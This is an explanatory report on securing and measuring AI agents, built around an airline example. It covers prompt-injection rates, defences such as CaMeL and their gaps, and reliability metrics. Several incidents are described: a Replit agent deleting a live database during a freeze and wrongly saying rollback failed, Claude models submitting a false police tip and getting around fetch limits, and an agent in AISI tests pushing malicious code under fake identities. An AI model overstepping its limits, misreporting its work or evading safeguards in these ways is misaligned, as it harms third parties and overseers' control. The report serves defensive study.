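Attacks now rarely succeed against the best models. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack worked on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The score in Cross's (2026) *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* comes from OpenAI's own October tests and leaves about 3% of cases unprotected. These rates come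 from different tests, so they don't show which model is safer.

Software around the model can reduce the risk further. In Anthropic's tests of the older Opus 4.5 in a browser, an attacker that adapted across 100 attempts succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with added safeguards.

People who search for new attacks still find them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which most real attackers cannot. But a real attacker can send the same email to thousands of agents, and at a rate of 0.5%, about five of every thousand emails would succeed. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful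 attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. But the company also found the model more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (Digital Matters, 2026) says the weakness is in text that users paste in themselves. CaMeL doesn't protect against this because it treats everything in the user's request as trusted. Agents trained on more attacks also became easier to hijack, according to Zorz's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), which warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

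Training a model to resist injections reduces task completion less than CaMeL does, but still reduces it. A cautious model may refuse harmless work, as Fable 5 did. An injection can also disrupt a task without achieving the attacker's goal. On the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an old model, completed 77.5% of tasks without injections and 62.6% with them.

| Approach | Protection | Main cost |
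|---|---|---|
| Remove one of the three capabilities | Blocks data theft, if no hidden route out remains | Every task that needs the missing capability |
| Trained resistance | Most attacks fail | Some refusals, and no guarantee |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add calls to the plan | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads, and tasks that the policies block |
| CaMeLoT on top of CaMeL | Also rejects plans with unsafe or missing steps before they start | More false alarms, and rules that someone has to write |
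| Multi-CaMeL | Extends CaMeL's protection across agents | Up to 15 points of task success beyond CaMeL in each agent |

An airline can use more than one of these defenses. A model trained to resist prompt injection may be enough for questions about gates and baggage. For tasks that combine bookings, incoming email and outgoing email, the airline has good reason to use CaMeL and pass the tasks it can't complete to staff.

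### What these designs leave open

False data can do harm even when it contains no instructions. Suppose a customer writes, "If the hotel has cancelled my room, cancel my flight too." The plan has two branches, and an attacker can choose which one runs by sending a fake notice from the hotel. Researchers call this branch steering. It doesn't break CaMeL's guarantee, because the customer asked for both branches. The airline's best protection is to confirm the cancellation with the hotel's own booking system, as with any doubtful tool result.

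A provenance rule might catch this case if the labels recorded that the message determined which branch ran, but CaMeL's interpreter doesn't always record this. Suppose a program sets `keep_flight` to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the message reports a cancellation. If the message reports none, the value stays "yes" and may keep its trusted label, even though it depends on the message. Multi-CaMeL has the same fault because it extends the same interpreter.

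Some tasks can't be planned without the untrusted text. A customer may ask the agent to "do whatever my travel agent's email says", or send a complaint that could be about anything. The planner can write a branch for each possibility it foresees and let the extractor choose among them. A complaint that fits no branch should go to a member of staff. If the airline instead lets the planner read the email, it again relies on the model's training.

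The interpreter enforces whatever policy it is given, so a flawed policy can let an attack through. Suppose the airline allows email to any address in the customer's contact list, because the list is in its own database. If another tool adds new contacts from incoming messages, an attacker can get an address onto the list and later receive the customer's itinerary, even though each call passes the rule. To prevent this, the database has to record where each contact came from, so that an address from an email is still treated as untrusted when the agent reads it back.

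## Limiting the damage the core can do with its tools

An agent can do harm with its tools even if nobody attacks it. It may misread what it has permission to do, work around an obstacle when it should have stopped, or pursue an intermediate goal further than anyone wanted. Contracts and runtime monitors help only when a rule covers the case, so the designer also has to limit what the core can do when the rules are incomplete.

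### Three incidents without an attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was building software with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. Tom's Hardware reported that during the freeze the agent deleted the production database, which held the live data. The agent then told Lemkin that it couldn't restore an earlier version, but he later wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post that LatestLY reproduces.

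The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could write to the live database even though it was meant for development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. According to Fortune (2025), Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The Stack criticized Lemkin for accepting the agent's word that the data was gone. That criticism is fair, and it suggests that users should be able to find and run the restore function without asking the agent.

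The second case comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip, claiming to have seen someone in the area. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report on the model's instructions. They forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September.

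Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Most of the other cases were what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction. In one case, a model queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee.

The software neither blocked the form nor alerted anyone at the time. Anthropic has since cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it is also changing its training. Its new blocking software stopped every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so this is little evidence that the software would stop new ones. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude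 workarounds* that the report also omits the number of incidents and the share of runs in which they occurred.

The third case was more serious. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a hard security puzzle in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the task. Nine of these involved Claude Mythos 5. In the worst run, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

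AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had no dedicated live monitoring for the test, and general security monitoring flagged the behaviour about three days after it began. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the puzzle look impossible to solve legitimately. AISI is now adding fine-grained network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also requires a reason for granting internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in these tests.

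AISI stresses that the conditions were unusual, and it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere or be sure when the agent understood that its targets were real. Clearer warnings might not have stopped the agent. When Anthropic studied earlier security incidents, it edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

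### Fewer tools, separate logins and short-lived credentials

The first precaution is to give an agent only the tools its current task needs, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. An airline can give only look-up tools to the agent that answers questions about gates. If a customer asks to cancel, the host starts another agent that has the cancel tool. Somebody has to sort requests by type, and customers whose requests change halfway have to wait for the handover. A tool that can run arbitrary code defeats this precaution, just as it could bypass the seat checker.

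Narrow permissions also create more obstacles for the agent, and most of Anthropic's cases began with an obstacle. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules to solve them. An agent with few tools therefore needs an acceptable way to give up, such as a tool that passes the task to staff with a note on what is missing. Tests should count a justified handover as a success, or they will favour agents that try to get around the obstacle.

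Reading and writing should use separate logins, so that the database itself rejects any change from the reading login. Replit applies the same idea to whole environments by separating its databases, so the agent can damage the development copy but can't reach the live data. However, the copy goes out of date, and somebody has to transfer approved changes. The separation between reading and writing is much weaker on the web, because a browser that can open a page can usually also submit the form on it, as Haiku 4.5 did. A host can block form submissions, but some websites change data when a visitor merely opens a link.

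A credential is a password or token that proves to a service who is calling. The host should attach it to each call, so that the core never receives it and can't copy it into a log or an email. A short-lived credential might cover one booking for ten minutes. Long jobs will sometimes stall when a credential expires, and the service that issues credentials can break down. Even in ten minutes, an agent making one call per second could cancel 600 bookings if its credential covers all of them, so the credential should also limit the number of calls and the amount of money.

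### Containing network access

The safest network rule is to permit a list of addresses and block everything else. The airline's agent might be allowed to reach the booking database, the payment service and a few partner hotels, but it then couldn't check a small airport's website that nobody thought to list. For AISI, the drawback was less realism, since it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do with an ordinary connection.

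A permitted address can still be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, but a site that offers downloads may also accept uploads and messages. One of the four categories in Anthropic's report is the use of URL shorteners, which redirect a short web address to a longer one, to get around limits in Claude's fetch tool. The host should therefore check the final destination of every redirect.

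The containment itself may have faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. The company also added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a monitor is useful as a backup to a closed network but a poor substitute for one, because it has to recognise each attempt.

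### Making actions reversible

An agent with limited access can still misuse the tools it has. The airline can reduce the harm by cancelling bookings in two stages. The cancel tool marks the booking as cancelled but holds the seats for an hour, after which separate software releases them. Before then, staff can restore a wrongly cancelled trip with one click. However, the airline can't sell the seats during the hold, which matters most just before departure.

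Some actions can't be undone, only compensated for. The system can refund a wrong charge or apologize for a wrong email, but the customer has still gone without the money or read the message. Even an action that the database can reverse may have consequences outside it. If the hotel receives an automatic notice of the cancellation and gives away the customer's room, restoring the flight won't bring the room back. The designer should delay such notices until the hold ends.

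Backups fail for more ordinary reasons. The agent may have permission to delete them, they may be a week old, or nobody may have tried to restore one. The airline should keep them behind a login the agent doesn't have and rehearse a full restore. The rehearsal would also give staff a reason to doubt an agent that says its mistake is permanent.

### A payment that times out

Suppose a customer changes a flight and owes €240. The agent calls the payment tool, but the host receives no reply within 30 seconds. As with a cancellation that times out, the charge may or may not have gone through, so if the host tries again, it may charge the customer twice.

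The usual solution is an idempotency key, an identifier for the intended payment that stays the same on every attempt.

1. Before the first call, the host creates a key, such as `K7PQ2M-change-1`, and saves it with the amount and the status "pending".

2. It sends the charge with the key. The payment service stores the key together with the result.

3. After a timeout, the host changes the status to "unknown". It must not tell the core that the payment failed.

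4. The host sends the same request with the same key, and the service looks the key up before it does anything.

| What happened to the first request | Retry without a key | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | One charge | One charge |
| The service charged the card, but the reply was lost | Two charges | The service returns the first result |
| The service is still working on it | Two charges | The service reports a payment in progress |

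If 10,000 customers pay each month, one call in 200 times out, and the card has already been charged in 60% of those cases, then careless retries produce 30 double charges a month. At €240 each, the airline has to refund €7,200, and each customer has to notice the mistake or wait for the airline to find it.

The host has to create the idempotency key. If the core writes it, it may invent a new one when it retries a payment, and the service will treat the retry as a separate payment. If the key is made from the customer's name and the amount, the service will treat a second ticket bought at the same price as a retry, so it will return the old result and charge nothing.

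The payment service must also save the key and the charge in one step. If it charges the card and crashes before it saves the key, the retry charges the card again. Services usually delete keys after a while, so a retry days later could also charge the card twice. A host retrying that late should look up the payment first.

The core can also cause a double charge by suggesting another card after the timeout. A payment with a new card is a new payment with a new key, so both charges could go through. While the status of one payment is unknown, the host should refuse any other charge for the same change. If the status is still unknown after a few attempts, the host should pass the case to staff. This takes some extra storage, and the customer may have to wait several minutes for an answer.

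### Approval for what cannot be undone

If the airline can't reverse an action or make it harmless to repeat, a person should approve it first. Approval takes the most staff time of these measures. At 30 seconds each, reviewing 2,000 calls a day takes almost 17 hours, while reviewing only the 100 refunds above €200 takes 50 minutes. Reviewing fewer requests probably also improves decisions, because people who approve hundreds of harmless requests in a row tend to stop reading them.

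An approval gives little protection if it is based on the core's own summary of the call. For example, the core may write "refund the cancelled flight" when the call refunds the whole trip. The host should build the approval request from the call's actual arguments and require a new approval if they change. It also needs to add up related calls, because four refunds of €190 would each stay below the €200 limit.

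The approval step must be impossible to skip. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without the user's confirmation. If the payment service accepts only charges that carry a token from the approval screen, the agent can't make a charge without going through that screen. The person approving the charge can still make a mistake.

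### When derived goals drift

When a core learns and sets its own goals, a goal it derived as a means can also stop serving the goal it came from. *Problem Solving and Decision Making*, a set of notes from Temple University's course on NARS, calls this "goal alienation" and says it "becomes inevitable" when a system has insufficient knowledge and resources. The notes don't argue for this claim, but it follows from how NARS works.

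Suppose an airline gives NARS the goal that stranded passengers reach their destinations. Nine successes in ten cases support the core's belief that a passenger with a held seat gets there. The core derives the goal of holding seats by backward inference. This new goal has its own desire-value, which measures how far holding seats would bring about a desired outcome, and it becomes a separate task with its own priority. The new goal can then drift in several ways.

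The belief behind the goal of holding seats may weaken. If the next ten held seats fail to get anyone home, the expectation of that belief falls from 0.86 to 0.45. But the goal's desire-value came from the old belief, and it will change only when the system happens to process the two together again. The original goal may also disappear when NARS clears low-priority tasks from its memory, and the system could then keep holding seats after the last passenger has flown. The core may also fail to take a harm into account, because NARS uses only some of its relevant beliefs. For example, holding three seats for one passenger raises that passenger's chances but strands two others.

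"Inevitable" is a strong word for this drift. The design can't rule it out, but many derived goals are short-lived and do what they should. The incidents with language models are also a slightly different problem from goal alienation, in which an intermediate step stops serving the assigned goal. Anthropic says that in its earlier security incidents the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". Their intermediate steps still served the assigned goal, but the models pursued it too single-mindedly.

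For a core like NARS, the limits on its tools must not be among its revisable beliefs. If "never hold more than one seat per passenger" is a belief with a confidence of 0.95, enough contrary experience will lead NARS to abandon it, so the host should enforce it as a fixed rule. The host should also control the list of tools, because NARS can register new operations while it runs and could otherwise give itself more access than least privilege allows.

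Credentials should be tied to the task a person assigned and expire when it ends, even if the core still has goals left over. One advantage of NARS is that a host could require a chain of inferences linking each proposed call to a goal that a person has set and not withdrawn. This check would stop the core from holding seats after the storm had passed, but it wouldn't catch a chain that contains a mistaken belief.

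### The argument for separating the core from its tools

Some researchers think that this kind of separation could also make much more advanced AI safer. Most of the argument comes from three works. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes replacing the single general agent with a large collection of AI services. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want proofs that a system's effects stay within set limits. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act. The combined argument has five premises.

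1. An AI system is most dangerous when it combines intelligence, the means to act and goals that it pursues. Bengio and colleagues treat these as the ingredients of agency and try to keep the first without the other two.

2. Useful work can be divided into bounded tasks. Drexler argues that even the development of new AI can be a set of services, each with a limited job, budget and time. Rapid progress would then not require one system that improves itself and has plans for the world.

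3. The most intelligent part doesn't need to act. The Scientist AI would form theories that might explain the data, weigh them by probability and answer questions. It would have no stake in what people do with the answers.

4. Something else can check the parts that do act. Dalrymple and colleagues use a world model, which describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a bound on probability:

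   P(violation | plan, world model) ≤ ε

Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI itself as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability exceeded some threshold.

5. The assembled system keeps the safety of its parts.

If all five hold, people could use very capable AI without trusting its motives, much as mathematicians can accept a proof in Lean without trusting Claude. An airline's agent already works this way to a modest extent whenever the host checks its calls.

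### Objections and replies

The last premise is the weakest. A model that only answers questions becomes an agent if a few lines of code repeatedly prompt it for the best next action and carry out its answer. Services that each have a narrow job may together pursue a broad goal. In a small example from AISI's test, one agent left messages, accounts and other material on a public website. Later agents in separate runs found and used them, so the runs shared a memory that nobody had designed.

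Drexler replies that services may include agents, provided that their tasks have limits, and that designers decide how to connect them. The designer therefore has to list every route by which one part can influence another, including public websites and shared databases, and apply the limits to the whole system. Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't ensure that the total risk is acceptable. If a guardrail approves calls with an estimated chance of harm of up to one in 10,000, then 50,000 calls a day could cause up to five harmful outcomes a day on average.

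Specifications and world models are also incomplete. The instructions for Haiku 4.5 listed several forbidden acts but omitted the one that mattered. This is easy to fix for a single form, but nobody may be able to specify "harm" for a system that acts throughout society. Building a world model detailed enough to predict that system's effects looks at least as hard. Defenders can answer that a specification need not describe everything people value. It can permit only a short list of well-understood actions, and it can start in narrow fields where good models exist. That approach works well for an airline, but it gives up much of what people hope to get from advanced AI, which is help with problems that nobody understands well enough to model.

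A company that limits its AI to bounded tasks may also lose to competitors that don't. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that systems that act for themselves will beat systems that only advise, because they don't wait for a person and they learn more by choosing their own data and experiments. Drexler, however, expects customers to prefer services that are predictable and easy to direct. Bengio and colleagues would let companies keep their agents and use the non-agentic system as a guardrail around them, which reduces the competitive disadvantage of safety but doesn't remove it.

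Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which strengthens the commercial case for limits. Anthropic gave up live internet access in its internal evaluations, so at least one leading company has made a real sacrifice, although it did so after the incidents. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. If a public body whose job is safety can be too slow to update its limits, a company under commercial pressure probably will be too, unless somebody outside it can require a review each time it adopts a stronger core.

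## Measuring how reliable the whole system is

An airline can check every tool call and limit every credential and still not know how often its agent handles a customer's request correctly. To find out, it has to test the whole system, and the result may differ a lot from an estimate based on the error rates of single calls.

### How errors add up

Suppose a rebooking job takes 20 calls, the calls succeed or fail independently, and the job fails if any call fails. If each call succeeds with probability p, the job succeeds with probability p²⁰. The job's success rate is about 82% if each call succeeds 99% of the time, and about 36% if each succeeds 95% of the time.

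This formula can underestimate the success rate of an agent that recovers from errors. If 5% of an agent's calls fail but it detects and repairs four out of five failures, only 1% of its calls end in an unrepaired failure, and its success rate rises from 36% to 82%.

Correlated errors can raise or lower the share of jobs that succeed. Suppose the 5% failure rate comes entirely from a database that is down in one run in 20, when every call fails. The agent then finishes 95% of its jobs, because all the failures fall in the same few runs. But correlation makes retries less useful. If a retry fails independently 5% of the time, only one call in 400 fails twice, and 95% of jobs succeed. If the retry always repeats the original mistake, the success rate stays at 36%. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports, from the company's own tests, that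 retries tend to repeat the same wrong answer.

The measured success rate for single calls may also be too high. Developers often measure it on short tasks with correct inputs, but the fifteenth call of a real run follows a long history and uses values returned by earlier calls, which may be wrong. The airline therefore has to run complete tasks, each several times.

### Two agents with the same average

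Suppose two agents each complete 80% of the airline's test tasks. One always solves the same 80% and fails the rest, while the other solves each task 80% of the time. The airline would much prefer the first, because staff can learn which requests it can't handle and take them over.

Two measures separate these agents. If an agent solves a task with probability ρ and makes k independent attempts, then

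pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

pass^k = ρᵏ

When a system attempts the same task several times, we can measure the chance that at least one attempt succeeds or the chance that all of them do. A benchmark score is the average of either measure over the benchmark's tasks.

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic | 80% | Over 99.99% | 17% |

pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight drafts and keep one that works. Customer service needs pass^k, because a wrongly cancelled trip does harm even if the next attempt would have been correct.

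Real agents fall between these extremes. GPT-4o's pass^8 on the retail tasks in τ-bench was 25%. It would have been 2% if the model had had a 61% chance of solving each task, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time.

A tester doesn't know ρ, but can run each task n times and count the successes, c. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the standard estimates:

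pass@k ≈ 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

pass^k ≈ (c choose k) / (n choose k)

With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%, but this shortcut overestimates on average because it can count the same successful run more than once. Applying the formula to the average over all tasks is also a mistake, since it would give the steady agent a pass^8 of 17% as well.

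Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after further training in five areas of business. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the area. Its pass@20 hardly changed, but its estimated pass^k rose, so the training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. In banking support, where the average rose most, the measured success rate still fell on 28 of 104 tasks, though some of these drops are probably noise.

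### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four dimensions they found in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

**Consistency** is how similar repeated runs are. For outcomes, the formula is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. The steady agent therefore scores 1, and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

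Those scores assume unlimited runs. With few runs, an erratic agent looks steadier than it is because its runs can agree by chance. The expected score is too high by 4ρ(1 − ρ)/K, where K is the number of runs per task, so with five runs the erratic agent would score about 0.49. Testers should compare agents only on the same number of runs.

The full consistency score also covers how similar an agent's sequences of calls are and how much its costs vary.

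**Robustness** is how well success holds up when conditions change:

robustness = success under changed conditions / normal success, with a maximum of 1

Rabanser and colleagues average this ratio over three kinds of change: tool faults, new data formats (such as "2:00 PM" for "14:00") and reworded instructions.

**Predictability** is how well an agent's confidence matches its results. After each task, the agent rates its confidence c, here from 0 to 1. If y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

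predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

If the erratic agent always reports a confidence of 0.8, it is right on average and scores 0.84, but the number doesn't help anyone decide which runs to check. Rabanser and colleagues also measure discrimination, which is how often a successful task gets a higher confidence than a failed one. If the steady agent reports a confidence of 1 for tasks it has solved and 0 for the others, it scores 1 on both measures, and the airline can send every failure to staff.

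**Safety** combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm this does:

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity

Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and a task counts by its worst violation.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well in 99% of tasks and does the worst possible harm in the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If safety were one of four equal parts, those disasters would lower the overall score by only a quarter of a percentage point.

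### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times.

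The table shows the airline results for an early model and a recent one, from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.89 |
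| Safety (separate) | 0.55 | 0.96 |

Most of the gain in reliability comes from predictability. Haiku scores fairly well on consistency largely because it fails many of the same tasks every time. GPT-5.5's safety score of 0.96 also overstates its safety, since the model broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks. Another language model judged the violations, so these figures include some of that model's errors.

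Across both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Over the two years, reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning their average confidence is closer to their success rate. On GAIA, however, the confidence of some newer models is a worse guide to which of their answers are wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

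### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues found larger gains in accuracy than in reliability, but part of the difference comes from the scales. Even the least accurate model had a reliability of 0.69, which left little room to improve. From the lowest score to the highest, the shortfall from a perfect score shrank by 76% for accuracy and 58% for reliability. By this measure, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

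The consistency formula also penalises partial progress. If a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, whereas pass^k can only rise. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made their metrics independent of accuracy, and they chose the metrics before running any experiments. But an airline that wants eight correct cancellations out of eight should look at pass^k first.

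The metrics and benchmarks have also had faults. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version of the study, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. The formula used then scored a task as zero unless all its runs had the same outcome. With the corrected formula and updated tests, the tracker shows 55% to 87%. On GAIA, agents could find the answers in a file or on public websites, and they failed every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing. The group has fixed these problems, but it still uses only one agent program per benchmark, and another might give different results.

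In late November 2026, the tracker's newest model was from May, so the tracker can't show whether the trend holds for later models such as Claude Opus 5.5. A straight line through the first results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. Rabanser and colleagues reject that forecast because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They think reliability will remain a separate concern for agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences until those agents reach 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy.

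The study gives good evidence that a buyer can't infer reliability from a success rate. It gives weaker evidence that reliability generally improves more slowly, because that result depends on the metrics and on two benchmarks.

### Altered tasks and injected faults

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta reworded and reordered the instructions, and added irrelevant details and corrections, without changing the correct final state. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, and GPT-4o ended at about the same level. Gemini's drop was 14 runs out of 160, all on the same 20 tasks.

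Gupta also injected faults into 15% to 20% of tool calls. Agents completed 98.75% of runs when the faults were timeouts, 97.5% when responses were incomplete and 93.75% when the service refused calls after receiving too many. Agents sometimes gave up after a refusal when they should have waited. These rates range only from 75 to 79 runs out of 80, so the ranking is uncertain. A plain loop of reasoning and tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while a more elaborate agent that reflected on its failures recovered from 35 of 52.

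Gupta advises developers to expect an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark to succeed 70% to 80% of the time in production. Twenty invented tasks, two runs per setting and two models from 2024 are too little evidence for such a general rule.

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled faults almost perfectly, but their test may have been too easy. They set 20% of calls to fail. However, in their published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before it returns the fault to the agent. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time, and the agent would meet a fault in about 2% of its calls.

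### What varies between identical runs

An agent can behave differently even when nothing around it changes. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, 1,140 runs in all. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so any variation came from the models.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. Where a model's sequences were most alike (at least 0.90), it completed 90.2% of runs correctly, compared with 61.2% elsewhere. Variation in the arguments had no clear link with success. When two runs used different sequences of tools, they first differed in the first two steps 60% of the time. Vague requests made the arguments less consistent, with a similarity of 0.52 compared with 0.72 for clear requests.

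Yagubyan suggests comparing each run's first two calls with a reference trace and flagging any difference. This takes little compute and needs no correct answers, but the link between matching calls and success partly comes from the scoring, which counted a run as correct only if it called all the required tools. Vague tasks may also cause both the variation and the failures. Flagging every difference also treats a reworded email search, which is usually harmless, the same as one wrong character in a reservation code, which may cancel somebody else's trip.

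The order of calls varied less here than in the Princeton study, probably because most of these tasks needed only two or three calls. The final messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases, so an automated test should check the calls and the database, not the exact wording of the reply.

### How many tasks and how many repeats

A test result is uncertain because another sample of tasks might be easier or harder, and because the same task can turn out differently next time. For M tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu combine the two sources in one formula:

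standard error = √((τ² + σ²/N) / M)

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and σ² is the average of ρ(1 − ρ), which measures the noise between runs. Repeating each task more times shrinks only the noise part, while adding tasks shrinks both parts.

In their example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points. A tester who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would get 2.5 points and be far too confident.

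Suppose the airline can run its agent 400 times, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Assume the agent is halfway between steady and erratic, so τ² and σ² are both 0.08.

| Tasks | Runs per task | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | ±13 points |
| 80 | 5 | ±7 points |
| 400 | 1 | ±4 points |

Running 400 tasks once each gives the best estimate of the average success rate but doesn't measure consistency across repeated runs. Running 80 tasks five times each is a reasonable compromise. By the same formula, a success rate of 80% on the 26 airline tasks with five runs each has a margin of error of 7 to 15 points when used to predict success on new tasks of the same kind.

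Comparing two versions of an agent takes fewer tasks than measuring either one's success rate to the same precision, because both versions can attempt the same tasks. In the booking area of Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, each version's success rate had a standard error of more than three points, but the difference between them had a standard error of only 1.1 points.

### A test protocol

The airline could test its agent as follows.

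1. **Sample the tasks.** Draw several hundred different requests from real conversations, with extra ones from rare but dangerous groups, such as partly flown trips. Report the extra ones separately, or they will distort the average. Staff should check every expected outcome, and the agent must not be able to reach the answers.

2. **Repeat each task.** Run each one five times from the same starting database, with the settings that customers will get. Rabanser and colleagues removed deliberate randomness from the models' word choice where they could, and they warn that this may overstate reliability. Report average success, pass^5 and outcome consistency.

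3. **Reword the requests.** Write several versions, including hurried ones such as "pls cancel K7PQ2M, booked last nite", and have a person confirm that each means the same as the original.

4. **Break the tools.** Inject timeouts, refusals and incomplete returns, and count how many reach the agent. Include a payment that goes through although its reply is lost, and check that the customer pays once.

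5. **Return false data.** Faults that produce errors don't test whether an agent accepts a plausible wrong value, as agents often do. Replace a flight's status with the one from four hours earlier, and record whether the agent acts on it, consults a second source or passes the case to staff.

6. **Score the severity.** Read the traces as well as the final database. Count a badly worded reply separately from a lost seat, and have a person review every serious failure.

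7. **Set the release threshold before the test.** The threshold should depend on what the agent can do without a person's approval. The figures below are examples.

| Measure | Agent that answers questions about gates | Agent that cancels bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 95% | 95% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 90% |
| Success with rewording or faults | At least 90% of normal | At least 95% of normal |
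| Changes made on false data when a second source was available | Not applicable | None |
| Serious failures | None in 300 tasks | None in 3,000 tasks |

The airline should repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or a tool changes, and at regular intervals in case something changes without notice.

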